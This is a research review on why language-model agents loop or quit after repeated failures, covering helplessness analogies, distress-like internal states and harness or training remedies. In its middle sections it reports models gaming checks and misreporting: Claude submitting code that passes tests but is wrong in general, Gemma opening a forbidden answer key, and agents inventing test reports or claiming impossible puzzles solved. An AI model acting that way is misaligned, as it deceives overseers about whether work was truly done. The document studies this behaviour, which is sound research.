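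One experiment, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), has applied the yoked design to language models, though it concerns training. It trained two copies of the same model on a game. One copy's rewards depended on its actions, while the yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it did. The copies with control then learned a new task faster, and the result held for other starting models and at a larger size. Copies that had received no reward during the game learned the new task about as fast as the yoked ones. Control therefore sped up later learning and the lack of it did little harm, contrary to the original account of the dogs.

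That experiment measured how quickly a model's weights adapt to a new task. An agent's weights don't change during a run, so the result is weak evidence about quitting. There appears to be no published yoked test of whether agents give up on tasks after uncontrollable failures. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) covers a helplessness experiment on 96 students, but its agent is meant to simulate people. If such an agent didn't try to stop the noise used in the experiment, it could be imitating the students without any change in its own willingness to try.

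### Other reasons to stop

Harnesses limit the number of steps or tokens in a run, so an agent may stop because it has reached the limit. If the log records only the last action, a run the harness cut off can look like one the agent abandoned. An agent that can see its remaining budget may also stop early because another attempt wouldn't fit.

Training also affects how readily a model stops. A developer may reward a model for admitting it can't do something, or for asking the user before taking a risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 behaved so differently on the same impossible questions.

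Stopping can also be a reasonable conclusion from the failures. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of tasks are solvable, and that each new approach to a solvable task works with probability $q$. After $k$ different approaches have failed, the probability that the task is solvable is

$$\frac{s(1-q)^k}{s(1-q)^k + 1 - s}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, the probability that the task can be solved falls from 90% to 60% after five failures and to 20% after ten. An agent that stops at that point may be wrong about the task without being helpless. The formula counts only new approaches. Submitting the same rounding edit ten times gives almost no further evidence that the bug can't be fixed, so quitting then is harder to justify.

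A model might also do less for reasons unrelated to failure. If its training makes it reluctant to help with some kind of work, for example on ethical grounds, it might stop early without giving that reason. In a log, this would look very much like giving up. Running the same agent on an equally hard task that raises no such objection would help tell the two apart.

A distress-like state is another possible explanation, since some of Google's Gemma models quit after repeated rejection. Testing it would also require a comparison that keeps the amount of rejection the same and varies only the agent's control over the outcome.

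### A yoked experiment for agents

Such an experiment could begin with ten small tasks, each requiring the agent to fetch a file for the online shop. Agents in the control group get "no response" from the storage service until they find the right region code among six. Each yoked agent is paired with an agent in the control group and gets its file at the same step as its partner did, whatever it does. A third group gets every file immediately, and the harness adds neutral text to make its transcripts as long as the others'.

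All the agents would then receive a new job that requires a different kind of solution. A tool for converting product photos fails, and the agent has to find and combine two other tools. This job should take some effort, because rats showed helplessness only on harder tasks. The researchers would record whether the agent stops before trying the other tools, how many different tools it tries, and how often it repeats the failed call.

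| Result on the new job | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only the yoked agents quit early | Lack of control reduces trying, as in the dogs |
| Yoked and control agents both quit early | Failures or error messages reduce trying, with or without control |
| Control agents persist longer than both other groups | Control helps, and lack of it does no harm |
| No group quits early | No sign of helplessness at this difficulty |

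If 10% of the control agents and 25% of the yoked agents quit, the researchers would need about 100 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would have to set the temperature above zero, or repeated runs would be nearly identical.

Copying could produce a false positive. The control agents' transcripts contain examples of changing something and succeeding, and a model might continue that pattern. This is why the region codes and the photo tools need different kinds of solution, though that may not remove the problem entirely. Copying could also lead the yoked agents to repeat themselves more on the new job. If a yoked agent repeats one request four times and the file then arrives, its transcript contains an example of repetition followed by success. Recording quitting and repeating separately would reveal this effect.

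The researchers could test for protection by giving some yoked agents five solvable jobs before the uncontrollable ones. If the analogy holds, these agents should quit no more often than the control group.

The experiment on the rats' prefrontal cortex is harder to copy in an agent. Silencing that area during the shocks changed how the rats behaved a day later. A researcher could suppress some of an agent's internal activity during the first ten jobs, but if the agent still wrote the same commands, its transcript would be the same and the suppression would not affect the new job. To have an effect, the suppression would have to happen while the model rereads that transcript to choose its next action.

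*Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) reports that repeatedly forcing helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock relieved their passivity. One success was often not enough. Maier and Seligman describe helpless dogs that escaped once and then sat through later shocks, and students who needed about seven solved anagrams in a row, instead of about three, to notice that all the anagrams followed the same pattern. Similarly, when an agent quits, the harness could run a working tool on its behalf and add the result to the transcript. An agent that had merely concluded that no working tool existed should resume after one such success, while a helpless one should need several.

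## Distress-like states inside models and the actions that follow

Some researchers have looked for distress-like states inside models and checked whether a model repeats itself, gives up or tries something new when such a state is strong.

Researchers study distress-like states in models with probes and steering. A probe uses the network's internal activity to estimate how strongly a state is present. Steering adds or subtracts the activity pattern associated with a state while the model is writing. If the model then behaves differently, the state affects behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

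### Desperation and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, looked for emotion-related patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the work. The team listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories whose characters feel each one. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity. The pattern for an emotion $e$, which they call an emotion vector, is

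$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}_{\text{others}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activity on stories about $e$, and $\bar{h}_{\text{others}}$ is the average on stories about the other emotions. The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as having characters and a plot.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one check, the researchers changed only the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm" vector less active.

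In a coding test, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" vector was weak at first, grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. After noticing that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, the model submitted a function that passed the tests but doesn't work in general. The vector's activity then fell.

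Steering showed that the state contributes to the cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often across a set of similar tasks, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less often. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in the cheating rate from 5% to 70%.

The model stopped submitting slow but legitimate functions and switched to a kind of solution it hadn't tried, so it was not perseverating. In the shop repair, the equivalent would be changing the test to expect $106.99. That change would add variety to the agent's log, as failing agents' made-up test reports do.

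Easterbrook's theory of narrowed attention could account for the result, but it doesn't explain why agents repeat themselves. On this theory, the model kept the central cue, passing the tests, and dropped a peripheral one, the function's purpose. A model whose attention had narrowed in this way could still try many different tricks to pass the tests.

Anthropic describes the vectors as primarily "local", meaning they reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to write and don't track a mood over time. When Claude writes a story, they temporarily follow the characters. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of such studies, adds that the model uses the same vectors for its own side of a conversation and the user's. The rise after each failure may therefore not be a mood that builds up. At each step the model rereads a transcript with one more failure in it, and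 the vector may be responding to that text. A local state would also be a poor basis for learned helplessness, which has to carry over to a new task.

The vector also became active during a long coding session when the model noticed how fast it was using up its token budget. In a long failing run, the budget shrinks as failures add up, so a high reading late in the run could come from either.

Steering a model away from calm produced outbursts in capital letters. Steering it towards desperation sometimes increased cheating without any emotional wording in its reasoning, so researchers who search transcripts for complaints will miss some distress-like states.

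### Frustration under repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured how much frustration models express. They gave nine models a range of tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer with replies such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model scored each response for negative emotion from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme).

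In eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of runs by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

Qwen and Claude models also repeat themselves, yet the ones Soligo and colleagues tested expressed almost no frustration. This counts against the idea that frustration makes agents repeat themselves. An unexpressed internal state could still contribute, as Anthropic's steering results suggest, but expressed frustration isn't necessary for repetition.

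The researchers also varied the conversation to find out what drives Gemma's frustration on the impossible puzzles.

| Version of the conversation | Gemma's average frustration |
|---|---|
| Every answer rejected | Rises from 1.5 to 5.5 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" in place of each rejection | Stays at about 1.7 |
| Answers rejected, model's earlier responses hidden | Rises from 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Answers rejected, whole history in a single message | Reaches 5.7 |

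Being stuck on a puzzle for eight turns did not raise frustration without the rejections. Hiding the model's earlier responses removed more than half of the rise that came with rejections, so part of the frustration comes from the model seeing what it already wrote. A model that has just read several of its own apologies is likely to write another. This looks like ordinary copying of emotional text. If so, the plain-repetition account could explain some of the frustration as well as the repeated actions. But hiding the responses also removed the failed answers, so the result doesn't show whether the emotional wording or the record of errors mattered more.

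The scoring scale makes it risky to relate these scores to looping or quitting. The scale's example of moderate emotion is "this is crazy, i give up", and its example of extreme emotion is one sentence written four times. A model that announces it is quitting or repeats a complaint will tend to score higher for that reason alone, so some of the correlation would come from the scale itself.

Jhaveri and colleagues cite this study as evidence that frustration worsens task performance, but the study didn't compare accuracy in frustrated and calm runs. Many of the puzzles had no solution, so no model could have done well on them. In the most extreme cases, Gemma's answers did degenerate into broken sentences and rows of sad faces.

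The tendency seems to come from the later stages of training. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Assistant training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. When the models continued a response from its first 20 tokens, 6% of the trained Gemma's continuations expressed strong frustration, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the trained Qwen and OLMo.

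Soligo and colleagues then removed most of Gemma's frustration with preference training on only 280 pairs, each with one calm and one frustrated response to the same kind of puzzle. The share of strongly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the drop extended to questions unlike the puzzles. Scores on mathematics and science benchmarks didn't fall. Readings from the middle of the network also showed less negative emotion, which suggests that the training changed more than the wording. But when the trained model had to continue a response that was already highly frustrated, it stayed strongly frustrated in 38% of cases.

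### Quitting when a way out is available

Neil Shah's *Gemma Gets Help* extended the experiment to twenty rejections. The opening instructions mention a command that deletes the model, which Gemma can use if it gets too frustrated. By the twentieth turn, Gemma had issued the command in 49% of 150 runs on mathematics puzzles and 36% of 240 runs on ordinary requests. It almost never did so in a control where the user accepted the answers and moved on.

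Repeated rejection can make this model quit. The result is weaker evidence of helplessness, because the experiment had no yoked comparison. The user rejected even correct answers, so no further attempt would have helped and stopping was reasonable. The instructions also tied the command to frustration, which may have prompted the model to role-play being frustrated.

Insults produced no more frustration than plain rejections. Encouraging replies that still called the answer wrong made the model about a quarter as likely to quit the mathematics puzzles. This could be an emotional effect, but the encouraging replies also told the model that it was getting closer, which is a reason to keep trying.

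Shah also rewrote the model's earlier responses in a calm tone, at turn 5 or turn 10, and then resumed the rejections. Frustration returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that the rejections regenerate the frustration and that it isn't stored in the history. This result and the partial effect of hiding the responses both fit an explanation in which rejection starts the frustration and the model's own words then increase it. Neither result is evidence of a lasting mood.

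As a remedy, Shah trained the model on 1,868 rejection-filled conversations in which calm responses replaced the frustrated ones. Afterwards the model quit in none of the mathematics runs and 1.6% of the runs on ordinary requests. In Shah's example, after thirteen rejections the retrained model calmly worked through a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball and repeated its correct answer, five cents. If distress caused repetition, removing it should have made the model less repetitive, but Shah doesn't count repeated answers, and one example isn't enough to show whether it did.

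Williams describes another test of quitting, in which Ren and colleagues gave models a function that ends the conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations that they rated as making them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests a simpler explanation, which is that models learn which topics are inappropriate and might both end such conversations and call them sad for that reason.

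### Doubt and persistence

Another line of research looks for a model's internal estimate of how well things are going. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to move through a maze of emoji tiles. One emoji earned a reward, one a penalty, and one a small penalty per step. They chose emoji without pleasant or unpleasant associations so that the model could learn their value only from the rewards.

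They then took the model's average activity on paths that ended on a penalty tile and subtracted its average on the other paths. They did the same for reward tiles. The two resulting vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they form something close to a single axis from bad to good. The axis also separated right from wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Steering had the same effects on a copy of the model that had not been trained on the maze, so the maze training seems to have used an existing axis.

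Steering towards the penalty end made the model more negative in tone, less confident in its answers and more likely to refuse requests. On mathematics problems, it also caused what the researchers call pathological backtracking. The model interrupted sound reasoning with remarks such as "Wait — I think I made a mistake", then expressed doubt about the correction, and then about that doubt.

A program that counts repeated phrases would flag such text as a loop. In another sense it is the opposite of perseveration, because the model abandons ideas too easily, including correct ones. In the shop example, a perseverating agent would never have looked at the mistyped tax rate, while an agent steered in this way might find the error, doubt its finding and leave the settings file unchanged.

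In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar axis in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current strategy is to succeed. Readings on the axis differ between runs with and without backtracking. Steering the model towards the high end of the axis suppressed self-correction.

This points to an explanation of perseveration that doesn't involve distress. An agent may keep writing rounding edits because its internal estimate of success stays too high after the failures. The looping models in *TIDE* were nearly certain, which fits this explanation. If so, a distress-like state would help a perseverating agent by making it reconsider. In Carver and Scheier's theory, frustration plays much the same role in people.

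The evidence for this is still thin. Williams suggests that Han and colleagues' axis might represent the value of persisting compared with switching, and that the model might switch once this value drops far enough, but stresses that nobody has shown this. The maze couldn't test the idea because each tile turned into a penalty tile after a visit, so the model could never retrace its steps. Both axes come from small models, and steering can push a state well beyond what a real run of failures produces.

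### Seven rejections and an answer key

Jhaveri and colleagues ran the most careful experiments on ordinary failures, using Gemma 3 27B. They first checked that rejection changes the model's state without any steering. They used four settings with twelve scenarios each, and paired every scenario with a control conversation that had the same task and number of turns but left out the frustrating part. Another model scored the frustration in each final response from 0 to 10 without knowing which conversations were controls.

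| Setting | Rejections | Frustration | Frustration in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A user who dismisses answers and moves the goalposts | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| A user in a personal crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Jhaveri and colleagues also used probes, a version of Han and colleagues' axis, and a questionnaire about negative feelings. All of these measures moved towards distress overall, but they differed on where it was strongest. On the impossible puzzles, where the judge detected the most frustration, the frustration probe didn't change significantly. The researchers conclude that the measures capture a family of related states rather than a single one.

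Every conversation ended with an unrelated question about a refrigerator, and the responses to it showed almost no frustration. Questionnaire answers stayed negative for longer. The quick recovery in the responses is consistent with the local emotion vectors in Claude and gives little support to a lasting state like helplessness.

#### What the model did next

A second experiment used 72 new scenarios to test behaviour. The model received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key with a file-reading tool, agree with a false statement, or quit.

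The model misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections, a difference of 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 20.0). Both groups had the same number of turns, so conversation length alone can't explain the difference. Most studies of repeated actions lack such a control.

Almost all of the rise came from the model opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often after rejections. In one response, it wrote "I have exhausted all logical approaches" before opening the file. Like Claude when it cheated, the model tried something new after failing.

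The researchers counted quitting as misbehaviour and don't report it separately, even in the appendix. The overall misbehaviour rate makes a large increase in quitting unlikely, but a moderate one could go unnoticed because the rate pools seven settings. If quitting was the misbehaviour in one setting and became ten points more common there, the overall rate would rise by only about 1.4 points.

None of the studies in this section reports how many kinds of action a model tried, or how evenly it spread its actions among them. Williams also points out that none of the three studies under review tested whether the supposed emotional states bias attention, as low moods do in people. The studies here therefore give no direct evidence for or against the claim that distress-like states narrow a model's search. They do show that models cheat, quit or doubt themselves more.

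#### Whether the state explains the rule-breaking

A model could open the answer key after seven rejections without being in any distress-like state. Each rejection is evidence that honest attempts aren't working, and that evidence alone makes the key more attractive.

To separate the two, Jhaveri and colleagues read their frustration and desperation probes on the response just before each opportunity to misbehave. Among conversations with the same number of rejections, a reading one standard deviation higher on either probe was associated with an increase of 0.27 in the log-odds of misbehaviour, or about 1.3 times the odds. For a model that misbehaves 49% of the time, this would raise the rate to about 56%. The researchers had trained the probes on separate stories about setbacks that contained no misbehaviour. The judge's frustration score, which depends on the wording, did not predict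 misbehaviour once they adjusted for the number of rejections.

Seven rejections raised the frustration probe's reading by about 1.2 standard deviations. If the link between that reading and misbehaviour were causal, the increase would raise misbehaviour from 49% to about 57%, roughly half of the observed rise. The other half would have to come from something else, such as the information that the answers were wrong.

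Other factors could still explain the link. Two conversations with seven rejections each can differ in how close the model came to an answer, and a model that finds no way forward might both show a high reading and use the key. The analysis was also secondary, and the researchers added some of its controls along the way. It doesn't account for how many turns had passed in the conversations with neutral replies.

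Steering the model by adding the desperation pattern lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, while adding a random pattern of the same size lowered it by 4.2. The steering was weak, so the researchers count this as only slight evidence against the pattern causing misbehaviour. In Claude, by contrast, steering towards desperation greatly increased cheating. The experiments differ in the model, the strength of the steering and the kind of misbehaviour, and any of these could explain the different results.

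The effect of rejection also did not carry over to other work. The researchers gave the model worked arithmetic problems containing an error and measured how often it repaired them. It repaired them as often after rejections as before. A general loss of effort or attention, whether one calls it helplessness or stress, should have reduced the number of repairs.

#### Different models, same transcript

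The last test deals with a problem that affects any study of frustrated models. If fine-tuning makes a model calmer and it then misbehaves less, the improvement could come from the transcript alone, because the model has already written calmer responses by the time it gets a chance to misbehave.

Jhaveri and colleagues therefore had the original model go through seven rejections and gave the resulting conversations, word for word, to five fine-tuned versions. Because the failure record is the same for every model, any difference in the next response has to come from the models' weights. The original model misbehaved in 64.7% of cases. The last column shows the part of each change that was specific to rejection, after subtracting the change that also occurred after neutral conversations.

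| Fine-tuning | Frustration probe (standard deviations) | Misbehaviour (percentage points) | Specific to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, with practice at finding errors | −0.42 | −18.5 | −3.8 |
| Neutral solutions, with the same practice | −0.31 | −16.3 | +2.0 |
| Calm solutions only | −0.32 | −11.7 | +2.6 |
| Training towards a joyful character | −0.66 | −29.2 | −12.5 |
| Documents presenting failure as normal | −1.07 | −39.1 | −18.7 |

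All five versions showed lower readings and misbehaved less. For the first three, the improvement was about as large after neutral conversations as after rejection, so the training seems to have made the model better behaved in general without changing how it reacts to failure. Only the last two rows show a rejection-specific effect clearly different from zero.

Those two versions also became worse at correcting errors. The joyful model caught 24.5% of planted mistakes, compared with 40.5% for the original. The model that had read about failure as normal repaired far fewer faulty steps and flagged 21% of correct solutions as wrong, up from 10%. This would be a bad trade for an agent that keeps repeating failed actions. The shop agent needs to doubt its diagnosis when the 106.99 doesn't change, and training that makes a model less sensitive to rejection may reduce that doubt along with the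 frustration.

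## Changes that stop the repetition

Other researchers work on the repetition directly instead of making the model calmer. They clear the transcript, change what the agent observes, block repeated calls or retrain the model.

To learn about the cause of the repetition from a change that stops it, we need to know whether the agent then tries other kinds of action or only stops making exact repeats. We also need to know whether the change would work just as well on a model without any distress-like state. If it would, its success is no evidence that distress caused the repetition.

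### When to restart

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repeated repair stops paying off. They gave 18 models the 164 short Python problems of a benchmark called HumanEval. When a program failed, the model saw the error and could try again, up to five times. The effectiveness of an attempt is the share of still-unsolved problems that it solves. Adnan and Kuhn fitted an exponential curve to it:

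$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

$E_0$ is the effectiveness of the first answer, $t$ is the number of repair attempts so far and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. The curve has lost $\theta$ percent of its starting value at

$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{100}{100-\theta},$$

and rounding this up gives the moment to restart. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, $\lambda$ is 0.97, so effectiveness has halved after 0.7 attempts and fallen by 80% after 1.7. The model should therefore start again after its first repair attempt or its second, depending on the threshold. A restart deletes the whole conversation and leaves only the original problem.

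The table gives the share of problems solved by five of the nine models that Adnan and Kuhn tested with restarts. Every condition allowed up to six attempts.

| Model | No restart | Restart after 50% loss | Restart after 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Codestral-22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
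| Phi-4-14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |

Llama solved 16 more of the 164 problems. Several of the other changes are a single problem in either direction, which is too small to interpret. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025), scores on the same benchmark varied by about one percentage point between runs of the same system.

#### How much of the decay is selection

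The curve can fall even if models don't get worse at repair, because each attempt solves mostly easy problems and leaves the hard ones. For example, it would fall for a model that, on every attempt, has an 80% chance of solving each of 60 easy problems and a 5% chance of solving each of 40 hard ones.

| Attempt | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 60 | 40 | 50% |
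| First repair | 12 | 38 | 23% |
| Second repair | 2.4 | 36.1 | 10% |
| Third repair | 0.5 | 34.3 | 6% |

This model appears to lose 80% of its effectiveness in two attempts, much like the real models. An exponential curve with $\lambda$ of about 0.75 fits its first six attempts almost perfectly. Applying the formula would mean restarting after the first repair, although a restart could not help this model.

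Adnan and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-4's effectiveness fell faster than a smaller model's because GPT-4 left fewer solvable problems for later attempts. The same selection occurs when attempts are independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that for any one problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over a benchmark improves more slowly because some problems have a success rate near zero.

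But selection can't explain the gains from restarting. If only the mix of problems changed, a restarted model would do only as well as one that carried on. The weaker models gained eight to ten points, which suggests that something in the conversation was making the later attempts worse, or that small models write a new program more easily than they repair a wrong one.

The evidence for the timing formula is weaker. Of the nine models, six did better with the earlier restart and three with the later one. Testing the formula would require comparing it with restarts at fixed or random moments.

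### Retrying with the failed attempt in view

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Zhanfu Yang models the harm that a visible failure does. A task has $T$ steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. In the first attempt, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$. After a failed attempt, the conversation is "contaminated" and each step fails with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$. An attempt then succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ the first time and $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$ after that, so the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

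$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

Yang applied this to published results from a coding agent from the company Verdent. The agent solved 76.1% of a set of real software bugs in one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If each retry had the same chance as the first attempt, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula gives $p_1 = 0.113$. With eight steps per task, the error rate per step rose from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries, a ratio of 7.1, which the paper calls the cascade ratio.

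The close fit is weak evidence, because two unknowns can always match two numbers. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of steps per task. It would be 3.7 with one step and 7.8 with forty. More importantly, selection fits the same data without contamination. If 81.2% of the bugs were within the agent's ability and each attempt had a 93.7% chance of fixing any given one of them, the agent would solve 76.1% of all the bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three.

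Yang's comparison data suggest that selection has a large effect. Two other agents started fresh on each retry, so earlier attempts could not contaminate their conversations, yet they fell even further short of the success rates expected if every attempt had the same chance of success. One solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, against a prediction of 86.7%, and the other solved 44.1%, against 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty, which the predictions don't account for.

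Studies that hold the task fixed give better evidence of contamination. In a study by Chen, Xu and colleagues, models usually repeated a wrong answer more often when they could see it than when they started fresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models. In those runs, a call that departed from the standard solution was followed by another departure 22.7 percentage points more often. Such departures need not be repetitions, so this result supports the general claim that errors lead to more errors, rather than the narrower claim that agents get stuck.

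### Why a clean retry can also cause repetition

Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry, but the clean retry caused the most repetition of all the harnesses Gumaan tested. Both can be right, because Gumaan's agent always chose the most likely token. Adnan and Kuhn's restarts can only have helped if their models chose tokens with some randomness, because a fully deterministic model would have written the same first program again.

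After a restart, the agent samples again from its original preferences. In the shop repair, suppose again that at temperature 1 each attempt has a 30% chance of being the rounding edit and a 14% chance of looking in each of five other places, one of which is the settings file. With four fresh attempts, the agent looks in that file at least once in 45% of runs at temperature 1, 36% at 0.5, 8% at 0.2 and never at zero.

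Deleting the failure also removes useful information. An agent that remembered its failed options and never repeated them would reach the settings file within four attempts in 63% of runs at temperature 1, compared with 45% for the agent that forgets. The ideal harness would therefore keep the information but remove the tendency to repeat the action. Gumaan similarly concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but that the change should not be the failed action itself.

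More randomness can reduce repetition without improving task success. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) studied agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in the words of an action over several passes. Lower temperatures produced more repeated actions in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the settings with fewer repeats did not always solve more tasks.

Restarting can widen a search, but only as far as the model's first preferences allow. Its success is weak evidence about whether distress causes repetition, because clearing the conversation removes both the failed words that a model might copy and the rejections that might put it in a distress-like state. Gumaan's record is better evidence for telling these explanations apart, because it kept the news of the failure, dropped the words of the call, and still removed most of the tendency to repeat.

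### Noisier observations

*Probing an Embodied LLM* changed what the agent saw and left its transcript in place. The agent's task is a lockbox with four joints, each with two positions, and whether a joint moves depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to work out these dependencies by trying joints, and it fails if it hasn't moved the target joint within 20 steps.

With a real robot, OpenAI's o1 solved the box in 80% of trials whether it saw camera images or an exact written description. It reached that rate after 11 steps with ordinary images and after 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the images far more often. There were only ten trials per condition, so the researchers tested the effect of misreading in a simulation with GPT-4o. With a set probability, the simulation reported the opposite of what an action had done, for example that a joint had moved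 when it had stayed still.

GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate and about 2.85 times as many when 40% of them were false. Its success fell again when the share of false reports rose above 40%. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained an action loop, defined as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice or more in a trial. Loops were about 26% less common when 40% of the reports were false.

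That definition makes loops look more harmful than they may be. An agent that picked among the four joints at random would produce a loop in roughly three quarters of full-length trials, but in fewer than a fifth of trials that ended after ten steps. A trial ends when the agent succeeds, so successful trials would contain fewer loops even if looping did no harm. Trial length therefore explains some of the −0.69 correlation between loops and success.

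The rise in success is more solid, because the researchers controlled the noise. It supports their explanation that unchanging feedback keeps an agent stuck, and it fits Gumaan's rule, since a false report changes the next context. They don't take it as a sign of better reasoning. The noise broke up repeated sequences but didn't necessarily lead the agent to new kinds of action, although with only four joints there were few to find.

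The experiment also can't rule out distress as a cause of the repetition. At the 40% level, the agent was falsely told that about four in ten of its failed pushes had worked, so a model that repeated itself out of frustration might loop less because it saw fewer failures. Varying the wording of the reports while keeping every failure visible would separate the two explanations.

### Detecting and blocking repeated calls

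Most commercial safeguards are simpler. The harness detects repeated calls, then reminds the agent, refuses the call or ends the run. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and stops the run after eight identical failing calls. Any change to the arguments resets the count, so the shop agent could keep writing different rounding edits until its budget ran out.

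The detector in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each call's name and arguments with the 20 most recent calls and reacts within three repetitions. The developers added it because their existing step limits and counters reacted to any repeated type of tool, and only after many more steps. It would probably catch the shop agent, which reruns the same test after every edit. But it could also flag a careful programmer who does this while fixing one bug after another, because it doesn't check the results. OpenHands avoids that false alarm by requiring the same action to return the same result four times in a row, though an agent waiting for a slow job would still trigger its check.

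Some tools check an agent's source code for loops without a limit before the agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes one such tool. All six of its false alarms were loops that had a limit the tool could not detect. It also missed seven real cases that other tools had found.

A reminder can work well when the agent only needs to notice that it has finished. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, an open model tended to call a tool again when it should have written its summary. A reminder ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. These agents had not failed, so the result is weak evidence about agents that are stuck on a problem.

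In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues tested whether blocking repeated calls makes a model less likely to attempt them. Their harness refused any repeated call and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it solved 25.3% of tasks with the blocker and 25.1% without it. The blocker thus prevented repeated calls from running without reducing the model's tendency to attempt them. Because a blocker checks only the calls, it would work the same way whatever state the model was in.

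### Training agents not to repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues then trained the model to prefer actions that break a loop over repeated calls. Their method pairs a repeated call from the agent's own run with the first later action that breaks the loop. In one run, the agent had to count groups of online servers and searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found. Training taught the model to prefer marking the server over searching again. The method needs no correct answers, since repeated calls can be identified from the run itself.

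With summarised transcripts, this cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the model tried to repeat a call in only 13.6% of tasks. Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.67, so the agent did not use the steps it saved to search further. The same pattern would appear if the agent had learned to quit earlier. Success rates rose more in the larger models, by about seven percentage points at both 14 and 32 billion parameters.

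Training only on the good example in each pair left loops in 37.7% of runs, so most of the improvement came from learning what to avoid. The method is therefore better suited to stopping exact repeats than to correcting a mistaken diagnosis. If an agent made eight different rounding edits, the method could learn only from the repeated test runs, because no edit was repeated.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* uses a broader signal. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the agent loses a small amount whenever an observation has already appeared in the same run:

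$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\gamma & \text{if the new observation is a repeat} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers set $\gamma$ to one fortieth of the reward for solving the task. They give no bonus for novelty, because an agent could collect it by wandering. But over a run of fixed length, the total penalty is still smallest when the agent has seen as many different things as possible.

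The rule compares results instead of actions, so an agent can't avoid it by rewording a useless action. In the shop repair, each new rounding edit produces the same result, "expected 107.00, got 106.99". The penalty for eight such edits would equal a fifth of the reward for a correct repair.

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, with identical settings except for the penalty, then tested both on household tasks in rooms neither had seen.

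| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited per run | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Runs in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid actions per run, after the first | 10.12 | 5.09 |
| Valid action straight after an invalid one | 50.8% | 64.2% |

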